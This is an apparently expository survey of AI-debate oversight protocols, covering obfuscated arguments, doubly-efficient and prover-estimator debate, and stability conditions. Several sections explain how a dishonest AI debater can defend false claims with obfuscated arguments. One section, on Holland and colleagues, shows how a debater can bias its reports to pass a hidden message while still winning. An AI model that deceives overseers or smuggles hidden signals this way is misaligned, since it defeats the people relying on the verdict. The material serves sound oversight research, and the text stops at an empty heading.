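Barnes and Christiano offer the limit as an analogy, without proof, but a short argument supports it. Suppose an honest Bob needs only polynomial time, and so does an honest Alice once she has a suitable string $w$, such as a solution to the problem or notes for her argument. Now give $w$ to a judge who has no debaters. The judge plays both parts, using $w$ for Alice's, and applies the original rules to the resulting debate. If the answer is "yes", some $w$ lets Alice win against every opponent, including this imitation of Bob. If the answer is "no", every $w$ gives Alice a strategy that Bob's honest play beats. So $w$ is a certificate of the kind that MA requires. More turns do not get around the limit, and neither does cross-examination, because the judge can imitate the copies too. If Alice needs no $w$, the judge can answer the question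 alone.

In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) use half of this argument. They make an efficient Bob part of the judge, which turns any such debate into a proof by Alice alone.

Efficient debate cannot enlarge the class, but it can still be useful. The lone judge in this argument does all the debaters' work and asks the human reviewer every question, and a debate can spare the judge nearly all of that.

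In practice, the limit means that the whole argument, in steps the judge can understand, must be short enough for the debaters to write out and search for mistakes. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post proposed this, with each debater writing a full argument in advance and the other quoting its weakest passage. The reply was that this works but yields MA instead of the PSPACE they had hoped for.

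Barnes and Christiano think the limit also matters outside complexity theory. Experts are often justified in being 90 per cent sure of something they could not prove to a layperson in a reasonable time, because their confidence may come from having seen many similar cases.

### Certificates that Alice cannot find

The default ruling of "no" is reliable only if Alice can find a certificate whenever one exists. Suppose a contractor has hidden a back door in the company's program. The program prints a password whenever the 256-bit cryptographic fingerprint of its input equals a certain value, which the contractor calculated from a long secret phrase. Alice and Bob can both read this line of code, and both are practically certain that the program leaks. But Alice would have to try about $2^{256}$ phrases to find an input that triggers the leak. She can't show the judge such an input, so Bob wins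 by default and the engineer rules that the program is safe, even though the contractor can still use the back door.

A "yes" is reliable because of the rule that only a working input counts. If Alice pointed to the suspicious line instead, a sensible engineer would listen, but she would be arguing from plausibility, which the rule excludes.

The judge should therefore trust a default "no" only if there is some reason to think that Alice's search would have succeeded if there had been anything to find, for instance because she could try every candidate. Otherwise the judge needs a certificate from Bob or should decline to rule.

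### A composite number without a known factor

Limited computing power can also stop Bob from attacking a false "yes". In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the simplest case. Alice splits a problem into several smaller ones and answers all but one correctly, and neither debater can feasibly work out which answer is wrong.

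Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. It is the product of two large primes. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime, and gives this argument:

1. It has no prime factor below $X$.
2. It has no prime factor above $X$, other than itself.

She picks $X$ so that, as far as anyone can tell, the mistake is equally likely to be in either half. Bob knows that the number is not prime, because fast tests can show this without finding a factor. For example, if 8,633 were prime, $2^{8632}$ would leave remainder 1 on division by 8,633, but it leaves 7,020. This shows that 8,633 is not prime without revealing its factors, 89 and 97.

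If $X$ lay between the two primes, both of Alice's claims would be false, and Bob could attack either. She can avoid this by considering only possible factors up to the square root of RSA-2048. Every composite number has a prime factor in that range, and RSA-2048 has only one, so exactly one of her claims is false.

Bob now has to say which half contains the factor. If he could always do so, repeated halving would soon reveal the factor, just as fast answers to the yes-or-no version of factoring would. So if factoring is infeasible, he will eventually have to guess, and if he guesses wrong, he will be attacking a true claim.

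### One falsehood among a million claims

The second example uses only logic. Alice wants to defend a false claim $F$. She chooses a statement $A$ that, as far as anyone knows, is as likely to be true as false, and claims both $A$ and $A\Rightarrow F$ ("$A$ implies $F$"). Together, these prove $F$. An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. Since $F$ is false, exactly one of Alice's two claims is false. The false one is $A\Rightarrow F$ if $A$ is true, and $A$ otherwise.

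To defend either of these claims, call it $G$, she chooses another uncertain statement $B$ and claims both $B\Rightarrow G$ and $(B\Rightarrow G)\Rightarrow G$. These two prove $G$, and their truth depends on $G$ and $B$ as follows:

| $G$ | $B$ | $B\Rightarrow G$ | $(B\Rightarrow G)\Rightarrow G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true or false | true | true |
| false | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false |

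A true claim splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true claim and one false claim. If Alice starts with one false claim, each round doubles the number of claims but leaves exactly one false. After 20 rounds she has $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ claims. The simpler split of $G$ into $B$ and $B\Rightarrow G$ would add a second falsehood for Bob to find if $G$ were true and $B$ false.

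The judge must be able to check the final claims even though nobody knows whether the statements behind them are true. A combination lock with 20 switches is an example. Let $F$ be the claim that no setting opens the lock, when in fact one does, and let each round use the statement that a particular switch must be up. Nobody can test a single switch by itself, but each final claim is false for exactly one setting of all 20 switches, so the judge can check it by trying that setting. Alice's argument is equivalent to listing a million settings and claiming that none of them works. Bob may know that she is wrong because he saw someone open the lock, even though he didn't see the combination.

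Arguments in ordinary language can have the same structure. Barnes and Christiano saw such arguments when people debated physics, and they give a recipe for making them. Alice picks a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if her answer is wrong. She makes sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say, then argues for it and uses it to argue for other claims. After many repetitions, either she is defending something true, or she has accumulated many false assumptions from which she can argue for almost anything.

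### Why an honest long argument looks the same

Suppose an honest debater also presents an argument of a million steps, all correct and all needed for the conclusion. The opponent says that there must be a mistake but cannot say where. In the dishonest case, Bob truthfully says the same about Alice's argument. If the judge checks 1,000 steps at random, they will all be correct in the honest case, and 99.9 per cent of the time in the dishonest case too. To find the single flaw with probability $2/3$, the judge would have to check about 700,000 steps.

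If the judge accepts any argument in which no one has exhibited a flaw, the obfuscated argument wins. But rejecting an argument whenever the opponent insists that it contains a flaw would mean rejecting every long argument, including the honest ones.

Bob could try to shift the debate to whether anyone could be expected to find a flaw in an argument like Alice's. This might well work for RSA-2048. He can explain that finding the false half amounts to factoring, whereas the proof that his primality test works is short enough to check in full. A failure to find mistakes is then evidence for his argument but not for hers. Barnes and Christiano accept this, and do not believe that this particular example would defeat a real debate.

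They expect the move to fail in less clear-cut cases. Bob may not know whether a flaw in the argument could be found. Or he may know from experience that this way of approaching a problem hides mistakes, but be unable to convey that experience to the judge. The judge can't identify the dishonest argument by its length, since honest arguments can be just as long and just as dependent on every step. Asking whether the argument reflects how the debater reached the answer doesn't help either, because an honest debater who relied on a trained intuition also has to construct some other argument for the judge.

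Debate is unnecessary with enough computing power to check every step. Barnes and Christiano point out that both sides could write out their full arguments and have a model trained to imitate a human checker read them. Sampling a few steps is enough only if the conclusion would still hold despite a few errors, and later protocols rely on this property.

### Debates in which the honest side has time to win

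Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid obfuscated arguments by restricting the questions. Their *doubly-efficient debate* covers computations that the honest debater can carry out in full, and it limits both sides of the table:

- The honest debater runs in polynomial time and must still win against an opponent with unlimited time.
- The judge's time grows at most linearly with the length of the question and of a single query to the human reviewer, and the judge makes few queries, ideally a fixed number.

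The basic protocol applies the single-step check to a computation of $T$ steps, which may include human judgements. Wherever the computation needs a human judgement, Alice writes down her prediction of it. The judge asks the reviewer at most one question.

Bob can always find a flaw if there is one, because he has time to run the computation himself. A record with a false result must contain a flaw, however long Alice spent on it. She cannot use the factoring trick either, because the debaters have agreed on the computation in advance and she cannot replace it with an argument whose steps Bob is unable to evaluate.

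Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the first two rows of the following table, which cover judges without randomness. The third row covers reviewers whose answers vary. Here $S$ is the memory the computation uses, $\ell$ is the length of a query and $K$ measures sensitivity to small changes in the reviewer's answers. All entries omit constant factors.

| Form of debate | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
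|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated halving | $T\log T$ | $S\log T$ | constant |
| Full record, with cross-examination | $T\log T$ | $\ell\log T$ | constant |
| Varying answers, with cross-examination | $K^2\,T\log T$ | $K^2+\ell\log T$ | $K^2$ |

In the first row, the judge reads one full copy of the memory per round, which explains the factor $S$. In the second row, Alice fixes the entire record, and the judge reads only the entries that bear on the disputed step. The best comparable single-prover protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite requires judge time proportional to $S^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and fails when the computation consults an oracle.

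A company that wanted a million verdicts on a long contract would therefore need its reviewer to give only one in each debate, and the debaters would predict the rest. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running the debates without people and trust Alice's output as long as Bob doesn't object.

### Reviewers who do not always agree

People may answer the same question differently, and one person may answer it differently on different days. To model this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the oracle answer each question at random, with a fixed probability of "yes" for that question. The computation's output then also varies, and the correct answer is the one it gives at least two thirds of the time.

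A full record no longer works, because Alice could choose convenient answers, as she could choose the noise in a halving debate. The debaters therefore build the record together, one step at a time:

1. Alice states the probability $\hat p_t$ that the next bit is 1, given the record so far.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. Separate copies of the debaters choose these numbers, so neither can depend on the other.
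3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. The next bit is 1 if the result is at most $\hat p_t$, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob may stop the debate and dispute $\hat p_t$. The judge then puts the question to the reviewer many times and rules for Bob if the observed frequency is too far from $\hat p_t$.

If nobody stops the debate, the last bit of the record decides it. The sum in step 3 is uniformly distributed as long as one of the two numbers is, so a dishonest debater cannot control the outcome.

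In a literature review, for example, Alice might leave out a study and predict that three quarters of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob disputes her prediction, the judge asks a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters, even if Bob thinks the study is sound.

#### The Lipschitz condition

No finite sample can reveal a tiny error in $\hat p_t$. Alice could therefore shade every one of a million probabilities in the same direction, by too little for anyone to prove, and perhaps change the result. To exclude this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the computation $M$ to be *$K$-Lipschitz* at the oracle $\mathcal O$. For every input $x$ and every other oracle $\mathcal O'$,

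$$\big|\Pr[M^{\mathcal O}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{\mathcal O'}(x)=1]\big| < K\cdot\max_z\big|\Pr[\mathcal O(z)=1]-\Pr[\mathcal O'(z)=1]\big|.$$

If every probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than $K$ points. The protocol sets $d=\lceil 150K\rceil$ and keeps undetected errors below $1/d$, which limits their total effect to $1/150$. Even with the other sources of error, a debater who defends the correct answer wins with probability at least $3/5$, and repeating the protocol can bring this probability as close to 1 as desired.

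The condition allows some computations and excludes others:

- If the computation asks one question and repeats the answer, $K$ is barely above 1.
- A majority vote over many answers, each "yes" with probability 80 per cent, has $K\approx 3.3$, because the probabilities have to fall by 30 points before the result changes.
- If the vote is almost tied, $K$ grows like $\sqrt T$. The judge then needs on the order of $T$ judgements, and the debate saves nothing.
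- For the question of whether a reviewer would call any of $T$ replies harmful, $K$ is about $T$. If each reply's chance of an unfavourable verdict rises from zero to $1/T$, the chance of at least one such verdict rises from zero to about 63 per cent.

The constant is also large. To settle a dispute, the judge needs $192\,d^2\ln 100$ samples, which with $K=1$ is about 20 million human judgements for a single disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not try to minimise this number, and the version of the theorem that they proved in the proof checker Lean has different constants. But any version of the proof would need a great many judgements, because the judge has to measure a probability to within a fraction of a percentage point. The theorem shows only that the number does not grow with the length of the computation.

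### When Alice has to supply a witness

In the debates so far, both sides know which computation to run. More often, a user asks for a solution without saying how to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle this by having Alice first announce a witness $w$. The debaters then argue about the computation that checks $w$, which takes essentially the same amount of computation as before. This covers every question in NP if the reviewer always gives the same answers, and the questions in MA that have a Lipschitz check if the reviewer's answers vary.

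A witness can make a sensitive question manageable. If Alice names one reply that she says is harmful, the reviewer has to judge only that reply for the check, and $K$ drops from about $T$ to about 1.

The witness also has to contain any justification the check needs. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice's witness is a plan for answering the question and a step-by-step defence of that plan. The check goes through the defence and then carries out the plan. For the patch question, Bob may no longer have time to find a leaking input, so the witness has to include a proof that the patch is safe, though a safe patch may have no short proof.

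The time limit on the honest debaters applies only once Alice has her witness. Finding it may take any amount of time, or may be impossible for any system that anyone could build. A "yes" is therefore on firmer ground than a "no". When Alice wins, the judge relies on Bob having rerun a computation that he had time to run. When she loses, there are three possible explanations:

- Her witness was good, but she made a slip in the record of the check.
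- Her witness failed, but another one would have worked.
- There is no witness.

Only the third case makes "no" the correct answer, but the debate looks the same to the judge in all three. Bob's victory therefore refutes Alice's argument without necessarily showing that her claim is false. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that Alice can win if she is given a valid witness but does not cover the case where she lacks one.

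A designer could also let Bob bring a witness for "no". If both honest debaters are efficient once they have their witnesses, and nobody uses randomness, such debates settle exactly the questions in $\mathrm{S}_2\mathrm{P}$, the class for one simultaneous round. Alice's witness picks the row of the table and Bob's picks the column. This class contains MA, but a "yes" then also depends on how well Bob searched for his witness.

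#### Witnesses that must stay secret

Announcing the witness is a problem if the witness is confidential. Chiesa and colleagues give the example of an AI system that uses an employee's medical records to conclude that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to verify this conclusion, which depends on a physician's judgement of the records, but should not see the records.

They prove that for some computations with a random oracle, no debate in which only Alice knows the witness can keep it secret. Even if Bob and the judge follow the rules exactly, they can work out a valid witness by combining what they see. The proof resembles the argument about a hidden harmful reply. Alice could pretend that the oracle had accepted a witness that it never accepted. Bob and the judge can expose this only by querying the oracle on that witness, which requires knowing it.

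The obstacle disappears if the physician digitally signs every judgement. Alice can then use standard cryptography to prove that she holds signed answers supporting the conclusion, without revealing the records or the answers. This protocol does not need Bob, but everyone has to trust the physician to sign only genuine judgements.

### What the AI knows and the human does not

Doubly-efficient debate also assumes that the debaters can write out the computation in steps a person could judge. An AI system may have learned a much shorter method. According to a widely held thesis, any reasonable method of computing can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown, so a version that people can follow should exist. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, the polynomial might be $n^{100}$, which would make that version far too long to be practical.

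To model the gap, Brown-Cohen and Irving add a second oracle, $D$, which gives the AI's judgements, while $H$ still gives the human's. Each can answer 0, 1 or $\bot$, where $\bot$ means "I don't know". Whenever $H$ answers 0 or 1, $D$ gives the same answer, and $D$ sometimes answers 0 or 1 when $H$ answers $\bot$. Each judgement by $D$ can be expanded into a longer computation that uses only $H$.

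Suppose the AI's own reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each step expands into 1,000 steps that a human could judge. The full human version has a million steps. The debaters can try to avoid writing it out:

1. Alice writes down her 1,000 steps.
2. Bob names one that he thinks is wrong.
3. Alice expands only that step, into 1,000 smaller ones.
4. Bob names one of these, and the judge checks it with at most one question to the human.

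Alice has written 2,000 steps instead of a million. With three levels she would write 3,000 instead of a billion.

Obfuscated arguments defeat this plan. Alice can fill her first 1,000 steps with questions to which $D$'s answer is $\bot$, and assert an answer to each. For example, she could argue that RSA-2048 is prime by dividing the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claiming that none contains a factor. Neither debater knows which range contains the factor, so Bob would have to expand all 1,000 steps, and the plan would save no work.

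#### Testing Alice on a problem with a known answer

Bob could instead try to show that Alice is claiming knowledge she does not have. He multiplies two primes of his own and asks a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate which ranges contain a factor of the product. If she answers wrongly, he may continue the debate on his own number, where he will win because he knows the factors. If she answers correctly, he has to return to her original argument and attack one of its steps.

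For this to work, Bob must be able to produce problems with hidden answers, and Alice must be unable to distinguish them from the problems that arise in the debate. Either condition can fail. The first fails, for example, if the problem is to find a string $w$ that, combined with a given $x$, has a fingerprint of all zeros, because Bob would need the same infeasible search to construct a solved example. If the problem instead includes a target fingerprint $y$, he can easily construct one by choosing $x$ and $w$ first and then calculating $y$.

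A commenter asked why the copy of Alice could not answer "I don't know". The reply was that this answer would count against her only if the test problems were known to be about as hard as the ones in her argument, and that Brown-Cohen and Irving did not know how to state such an assumption usefully.

Another commenter thought that obfuscated arguments might be possible only in special circumstances, because they have to spread the chance of error over many steps. The reply distinguished mild cases from severe ones. In a mild case, such as a request for the best design of something, Alice may know that further work would improve on her answer, and giving Bob somewhat more computing time can expose that. In a severe case, such as factoring, a little more time does not help, because there is no partial progress between knowing nothing and knowing the factor. The model does not settle whether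 such gaps are common in the questions people would want to ask AI systems, which is an empirical matter.

### Winning while pursuing something else

Doubly-efficient debate is supposed to give the debaters an incentive to be honest. The version with varying answers has to tolerate small errors in Alice's probabilities. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that she can use this tolerance for a purpose of her own without greatly reducing her chance of winning.

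Their informal example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice argues correctly that it is, but she also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, though nobody asked about the cause. In the mathematical version, she holds one hidden bit $Q$, equal to $+1$ or $-1$. At every step she honestly estimates the probability, then reports that estimate plus $\Delta Q$, where $\Delta$ is small.

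If $\Delta<1/(16d)$, an honest Bob almost never has grounds to object. Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation itself answers "yes". But the record now contains slightly too many 1s or slightly too few, depending on $Q$. One bit of the record reveals almost nothing about $Q$, but the evidence accumulates. Holland and colleagues prove that, for a computation of $T$ steps, the record discloses at least a share of the uncertainty about $Q$ proportional to

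$$\min\{1,\ \Delta^2T\}.$$

The theorem assumes that every step is uncertain, with a probability between 1 and 99 per cent. For $K=1$ the largest safe bias is about $1/2400$, so $\Delta^2T$ reaches 1 after 5.76 million steps. If Alice increases $\Delta$ well beyond the tolerance, Bob notices and she is likely to lose.

The verdict remains as reliable as before, so this does not contradict the theorem about doubly-efficient debate. The weakness is in the incentive, because a reward for winning hardly distinguishes biased reports from unbiased ones, and even a weak preference of another kind can determine the choice between them. Holland and colleagues show only that the rules would do little to discourage such a preference, not that training would give a debater one.

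A partial remedy is to let Bob also challenge the average of Alice's last $W$ reports. Random errors tend to cancel in an average while a steady bias does not, so he can detect a bias of about $1/(d\sqrt W)$. Under the new rules, an unbiased Alice who is right still wins with probability at least $3/5$, whereas one with a steady bias of that size or more wins with probability at most $1/150$. However, the judge has to examine a whole window of reports.

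Holland and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only a steady bias. Alice could add $\Delta Q$ at odd steps and subtract it at even ones. These changes would cancel out in the average, but an observer who knew the pattern could still read the message.

A perfectly consistent reviewer would remove the tolerance for errors, but Alice would still have some freedom. Holland and colleagues give the example of a search with many correct results, in which a small bias in where it looks first affects which result it returns. Alice has a similar choice of witnesses. If a program leaks on 1,024 different inputs, she can prove that it leaks by naming any one of them, and her choice can carry ten bits of information to anyone who knows the code.

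## Arguments that survive a few errors: stable decompositions

Doubly-efficient debate protects an honest Bob by making Alice write out her whole argument, which may be far too long. If she expands only the disputed parts, she can hide a flaw where neither debater can find it. Hiding a flaw is much harder when the conclusion doesn't depend on any single step. Suppose an argument has a million steps and its conclusion holds unless at least 100,000 of them are wrong. If the conclusion is false, at least a tenth of the steps are wrong, and 44 random checks will find at least one of them 99 per cent of the time.

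Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020 that a judge could trust an argument only if random checks would expose its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it fails only when many steps are wrong. Theorems about two later protocols formalize the second case.

### Probabilities instead of accusations

In earlier debates, Bob had to say which of Alice's sub-claims was false. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in June 2025, he only has to say how likely each one is to be true. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the following rules:

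1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits the claim into $q$ sub-claims. A fixed rule, the *aggregator*, works out whether the claim is true from the answers to the sub-claims.
4. Bob gives a probability for each of the $2^q$ possible combinations of answers. A trusted computer draws one combination at random and applies the aggregator to it.
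5. If $\hat p$ is Bob's probability for the current claim, Alice's reward is proportional to the result (1 or 0) minus $\hat p$ if she said "too low", and to $\hat p$ minus the result if she said "too high". Bob's reward is the negative of hers.
6. Alice picks a sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 5 with the probability that Bob's distribution gives to it.

After $d$ splits, the human judge decides the remaining claim, and the judge's verdict replaces the random result in the last reward. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer.

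Suppose Alice again claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Bob knows from a fast test that it is not, so he gives her claim probability 0. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob cannot tell which range contains one, so he says that exactly one range does and that all ten are equally likely. Every draw from his distribution then contains one false sub-claim, which makes the whole claim false. This agrees with the probability of 0 he gave earlier, so Alice earns nothing.

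She now picks the fourth range, which Bob thinks has a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor, and says that this probability is too low. She splits the range into ten smaller ones, and Bob spreads the remaining 10 per cent evenly over them. After $d$ splits, he gives the last range a probability of $1-10^{-d}$ of containing no factor. If the judge finds none, Alice gains $10^{-d}$. If the judge finds one, she loses $1-10^{-d}$. Since her choices could not depend on where the factor was, the judge finds one with probability $10^{-d}$, and her average reward is zero.

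Alice has to show that Bob's probabilities are wrong, so Bob does not have to find the flaw. If neither of them can locate it, she cannot show that his probabilities are wrong.

### What an honest Alice needs

Bob could also use such vague probabilities against a true claim. Suppose Alice correctly says that all ten parts of a machine are sound. Bob says that the machine is faulty and that the fault is equally likely to be in any part. His probabilities for the parts are consistent with his claim, and each is off by only ten percentage points. After a few more splits, the remaining error will be too small to earn Alice much.

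To rule this out, the theorem requires Alice's argument to be stable. Let $z=(z_1,\dots,z_q)$ be the correct answers to the sub-claims and $M(z)$ the aggregator's result. The decomposition is *$\rho$-stable* if, for every $\varepsilon>0$ and every random $z'$,

$$\Pr[z'_i\neq z_i]\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for all } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[M(z')\neq M(z)]\le\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

So if each answer has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho$ per cent chance of being wrong, even if the errors are arranged as harmfully as possible. In the machine example, each answer is wrong with probability $1/10$ but the conclusion is always wrong, so $\rho$ is at least 10.

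The 2025 version measured errors in conditional probabilities, the probability of each sub-claim given the answers to the earlier ones. Chen, Li and Xun found that this made the main theorem wrong, repaired it, and joined the paper as authors in July 2026. Conditional and unconditional probabilities can differ greatly. For example, Bob gives the tenth part a 10 per cent chance of being faulty, but a 100 per cent chance if the first nine are sound.

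With stability, an honest Alice can make Bob pay for every lie. The reward for a claim with $k$ splits still to come has weight $\rho^{-k}$, so the stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round. Let $e_k$ be Bob's error about that claim. Alice always names the direction of his error and continues with the sub-claim about which he is most wrong. By stability, errors of at most $e_{k-1}$ in the sub-claims can shift the aggregator's average result by at most $\rho e_{k-1}$, so Bob gains at most $\rho^{-k}(\rho e_{k-1}-e_k)$ from that round. He gains $\rho^{-(d+1)}e_d$ at the start by disagreeing with Alice's correct answer, and loses $e_0$ when the judge decides the last claim. Compared with honest play, his total gain is at most

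$$\rho^{-(d+1)}e_d+\sum_{k=1}^{d}\rho^{-k}\big(\rho e_{k-1}-e_k\big)-e_0=-\Big(1-\frac1\rho\Big)\rho^{-d}e_d.$$

This is never positive for $\rho\ge1$, so Bob cannot profit by lying about the original question. An honest Alice therefore earns at least $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ on average, which is $1/256$ for $\rho=4$ and $d=3$. She must be able to answer every sub-claim she raises and have a stable way to split each claim, though other ways may be unstable.

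### What Bob has to compute

When Alice lies, the theorem does not need her argument to be stable. For every strategy of hers and every $\eta>0$, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward below

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta.$$

His circuit has on the order of $q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2$ gates, where $n$ is the length of the question. Each gate may query a copy of Alice.

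The proof starts with a Bob who considers all $2^q$ combinations of answers equally likely. If Alice has a test that distinguishes his predictions from the true answers, on average over the questions, the proof nudges his probabilities to reduce the difference. After at most about $2^q/\delta^2$ nudges, she cannot tell them apart by more than $\delta$. Each nudge uses only a test that Alice could carry out, so Bob needs little knowledge beyond hers. However, choosing the nudges requires the true answers, so nobody can run this construction. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him in some other way.

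Bob also needs a lot of computation. Unless $\eta$ is smaller than $\rho^{-(d+1)}$, it outweighs the reward for honesty, so Bob's computation grows with depth like $\rho^{2d}$. Checking every branch of Alice's argument takes computation that grows like $q^d$, so the bound beats exhaustive search only if $\rho^2<q$. For $\rho=4$, Alice has to split each claim into at least 17 sub-claims. The factor $2^{3q}$, which does not grow with the length of the question, is then at least $2^{51}$, or about two quadrillion.

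Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so the result assumes a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. In training, this would mean updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. If Alice can nearly always give stable arguments whose sub-claims she can answer, she answers more than a fraction $1-5\epsilon$ of the questions correctly in every such equilibrium, where $\epsilon$ can be as small as desired if Bob is large enough. The guarantee is for the average over a range of questions, so Alice may still benefit from lying about some of them.

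### Whether this solves obfuscated arguments

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum. In the comments, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving on related questions, asked why not, since the protocol stops a dishonest Alice from benefiting from such arguments.

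Barnes replied that the difficulty had always been telling obfuscated arguments apart from honest ones that look the same. The new protocol does not do this, because an honest Alice with only an unstable argument also loses. Barnes did not think it solved the examples from 2020.

Irving agreed with Barnes's original comment. The post had already said that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, and had left open whether most questions have stable arguments. Barnes's objection seems right on this point, because the theorem gives a precise condition under which honest arguments can win but doesn't show that the arguments people care about meet it.

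Barnes still saw two reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments might rarely arise in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument for what they know. The honest debaters in the 2020 experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. It might also be possible to design a protocol that detects when the debaters would know where to look if an argument contained a flaw. Mathematicians are in this position when they can quickly see whether a lemma is correct, even though a full proof would be long and every step would matter.

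Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving answered that in the model, both debaters have the same knowledge, for example because they are copies of one AI system. If Alice were a much stronger system, she could make arguments that Bob could not answer.

### Too sensitive, or worth a random check

In 2026, Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again splits the claim, but now she also answers each sub-claim, and the aggregator must confirm that these answers support what she said about the whole claim. If Bob shows that the result is too sensitive to errors in her answers, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of her argument, and they continue with that one. After $d$ splits, the human judge checks the last answer, and Alice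 wins if it is right.

In their example, an AI system has written a research paper that relies on a statistical assumption. The judge will accept the assumption if most of the correct papers in the field support it, so each sub-claim says that one particular paper is correct and supports it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the sub-claims are true. If there is really no majority, at least one sixth of all the sub-claims must be true according to Alice but actually false. When Bob picks one at random from the two thirds, his chance of picking a false one is at least

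$$\frac{1/6}{2/3}=\frac14.$$

Suppose Alice says 50 out of 99 sub-claims are true. A single error would reverse the majority, so Bob may have only a 1 in 50 chance of picking a false sub-claim from those 50, and he would have to check them all to be certain of finding it. Under the rules, he can instead object that her argument is too sensitive to errors.

#### Measuring sensitivity

The general measure is *fractional block sensitivity*. Call a set $B$ of sub-claims a *sensitive block* if changing Alice's answers to exactly those sub-claims would change the aggregator's result. The fractional block sensitivity of aggregator $M$ at answers $z$ is

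$$\mathrm{fbs}_z(M)=\max\Big\{\sum_{B}w_B\ :\ w_B\ge0,\ \ \sum_{B\ni i}w_B\le1\ \text{ for every } i\Big\},$$

where $B$ ranges over the sensitive blocks. One gives weights to the ways in which her answers could be fatally wrong, with at most 1 unit of weight on the blocks that contain any one sub-claim, and makes the total as large as possible. If the total is large, there are many ways to be fatally wrong that barely overlap, so it is hard to check for all of them.

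This is a linear program, like the bakery's, so duality gives the same number in a second way:

$$\mathrm{fbs}_z(M)=\min\Big\{\sum_{i}t_i\ :\ t_i\ge0,\ \ \sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge1\ \text{ for every sensitive block } B\Big\}.$$

Now each sub-claim $i$ has a weight $t_i$, and the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. *Certificate complexity*, the smallest number of answers that fixes the result, has the same form but allows only the weights 0 and 1, as *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) explains. According to *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Kulkarni and Tal, 2016), the fractional version equals, up to a constant factor, a measure Aaronson had introduced for certificates checked by a randomised judge.

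Suppose Alice says that two thirds of $n$ papers support the assumption. We can put weight $6/n$ on each of those papers. Every sensitive block contains at least $n/6$ of them, so it has weight at least 1, and the total is $\tfrac{2n}{3}\cdot\tfrac6n=4$. No smaller total is possible, because spreading weight evenly over all the blocks of $n/6$ such papers also gives 4 in the first program. If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself and needs weight 1, so the total is 50.

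A decomposition is $\rho$-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers is at most $\rho$. If a random pattern of errors affects each answer with probability at most $\varepsilon$, dividing the pattern's probabilities by $\varepsilon$ gives a permitted choice of the weights $w_B$. The errors therefore change the result with probability at most $\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{fbs}_z(M)$, and the best weights achieve this bound for small $\varepsilon$.

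#### Why Bob's random choice works

Bob solves the second program and picks sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i/\sum_j t_j$. Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong. Correcting all her wrong answers to the sub-claims would then change the result, so those sub-claims form a sensitive block and have a total weight of at least 1. The weights of all the sub-claims sum to at most $\rho$, or else Bob would have objected. So he picks a sub-claim that she answered wrongly with probability at least $1/\rho$.

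If he does, she again has to defend a wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies to the next split. After $d$ splits, the judge catches her with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so if she was able to find such an argument, a single loss in repeated debates shows that she lied. With 99 sub-claims per split, $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, Alice's full argument has $99^3=970{,}299$ claims at the bottom, but about 300 debates, each with one human judgement, are enough to catch a false answer 99 per cent of the time.

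Bob can also prove an objection to the judge. A linear program of this kind has an optimal solution with at most $q$ nonzero weights, so he can list the corresponding blocks and their weights, and the judge can run the aggregator on each block. Bob may take a long time to find the list if the aggregator is complicated, but for a majority vote a simple formula is enough.

### Why "no flaw" is the expensive claim

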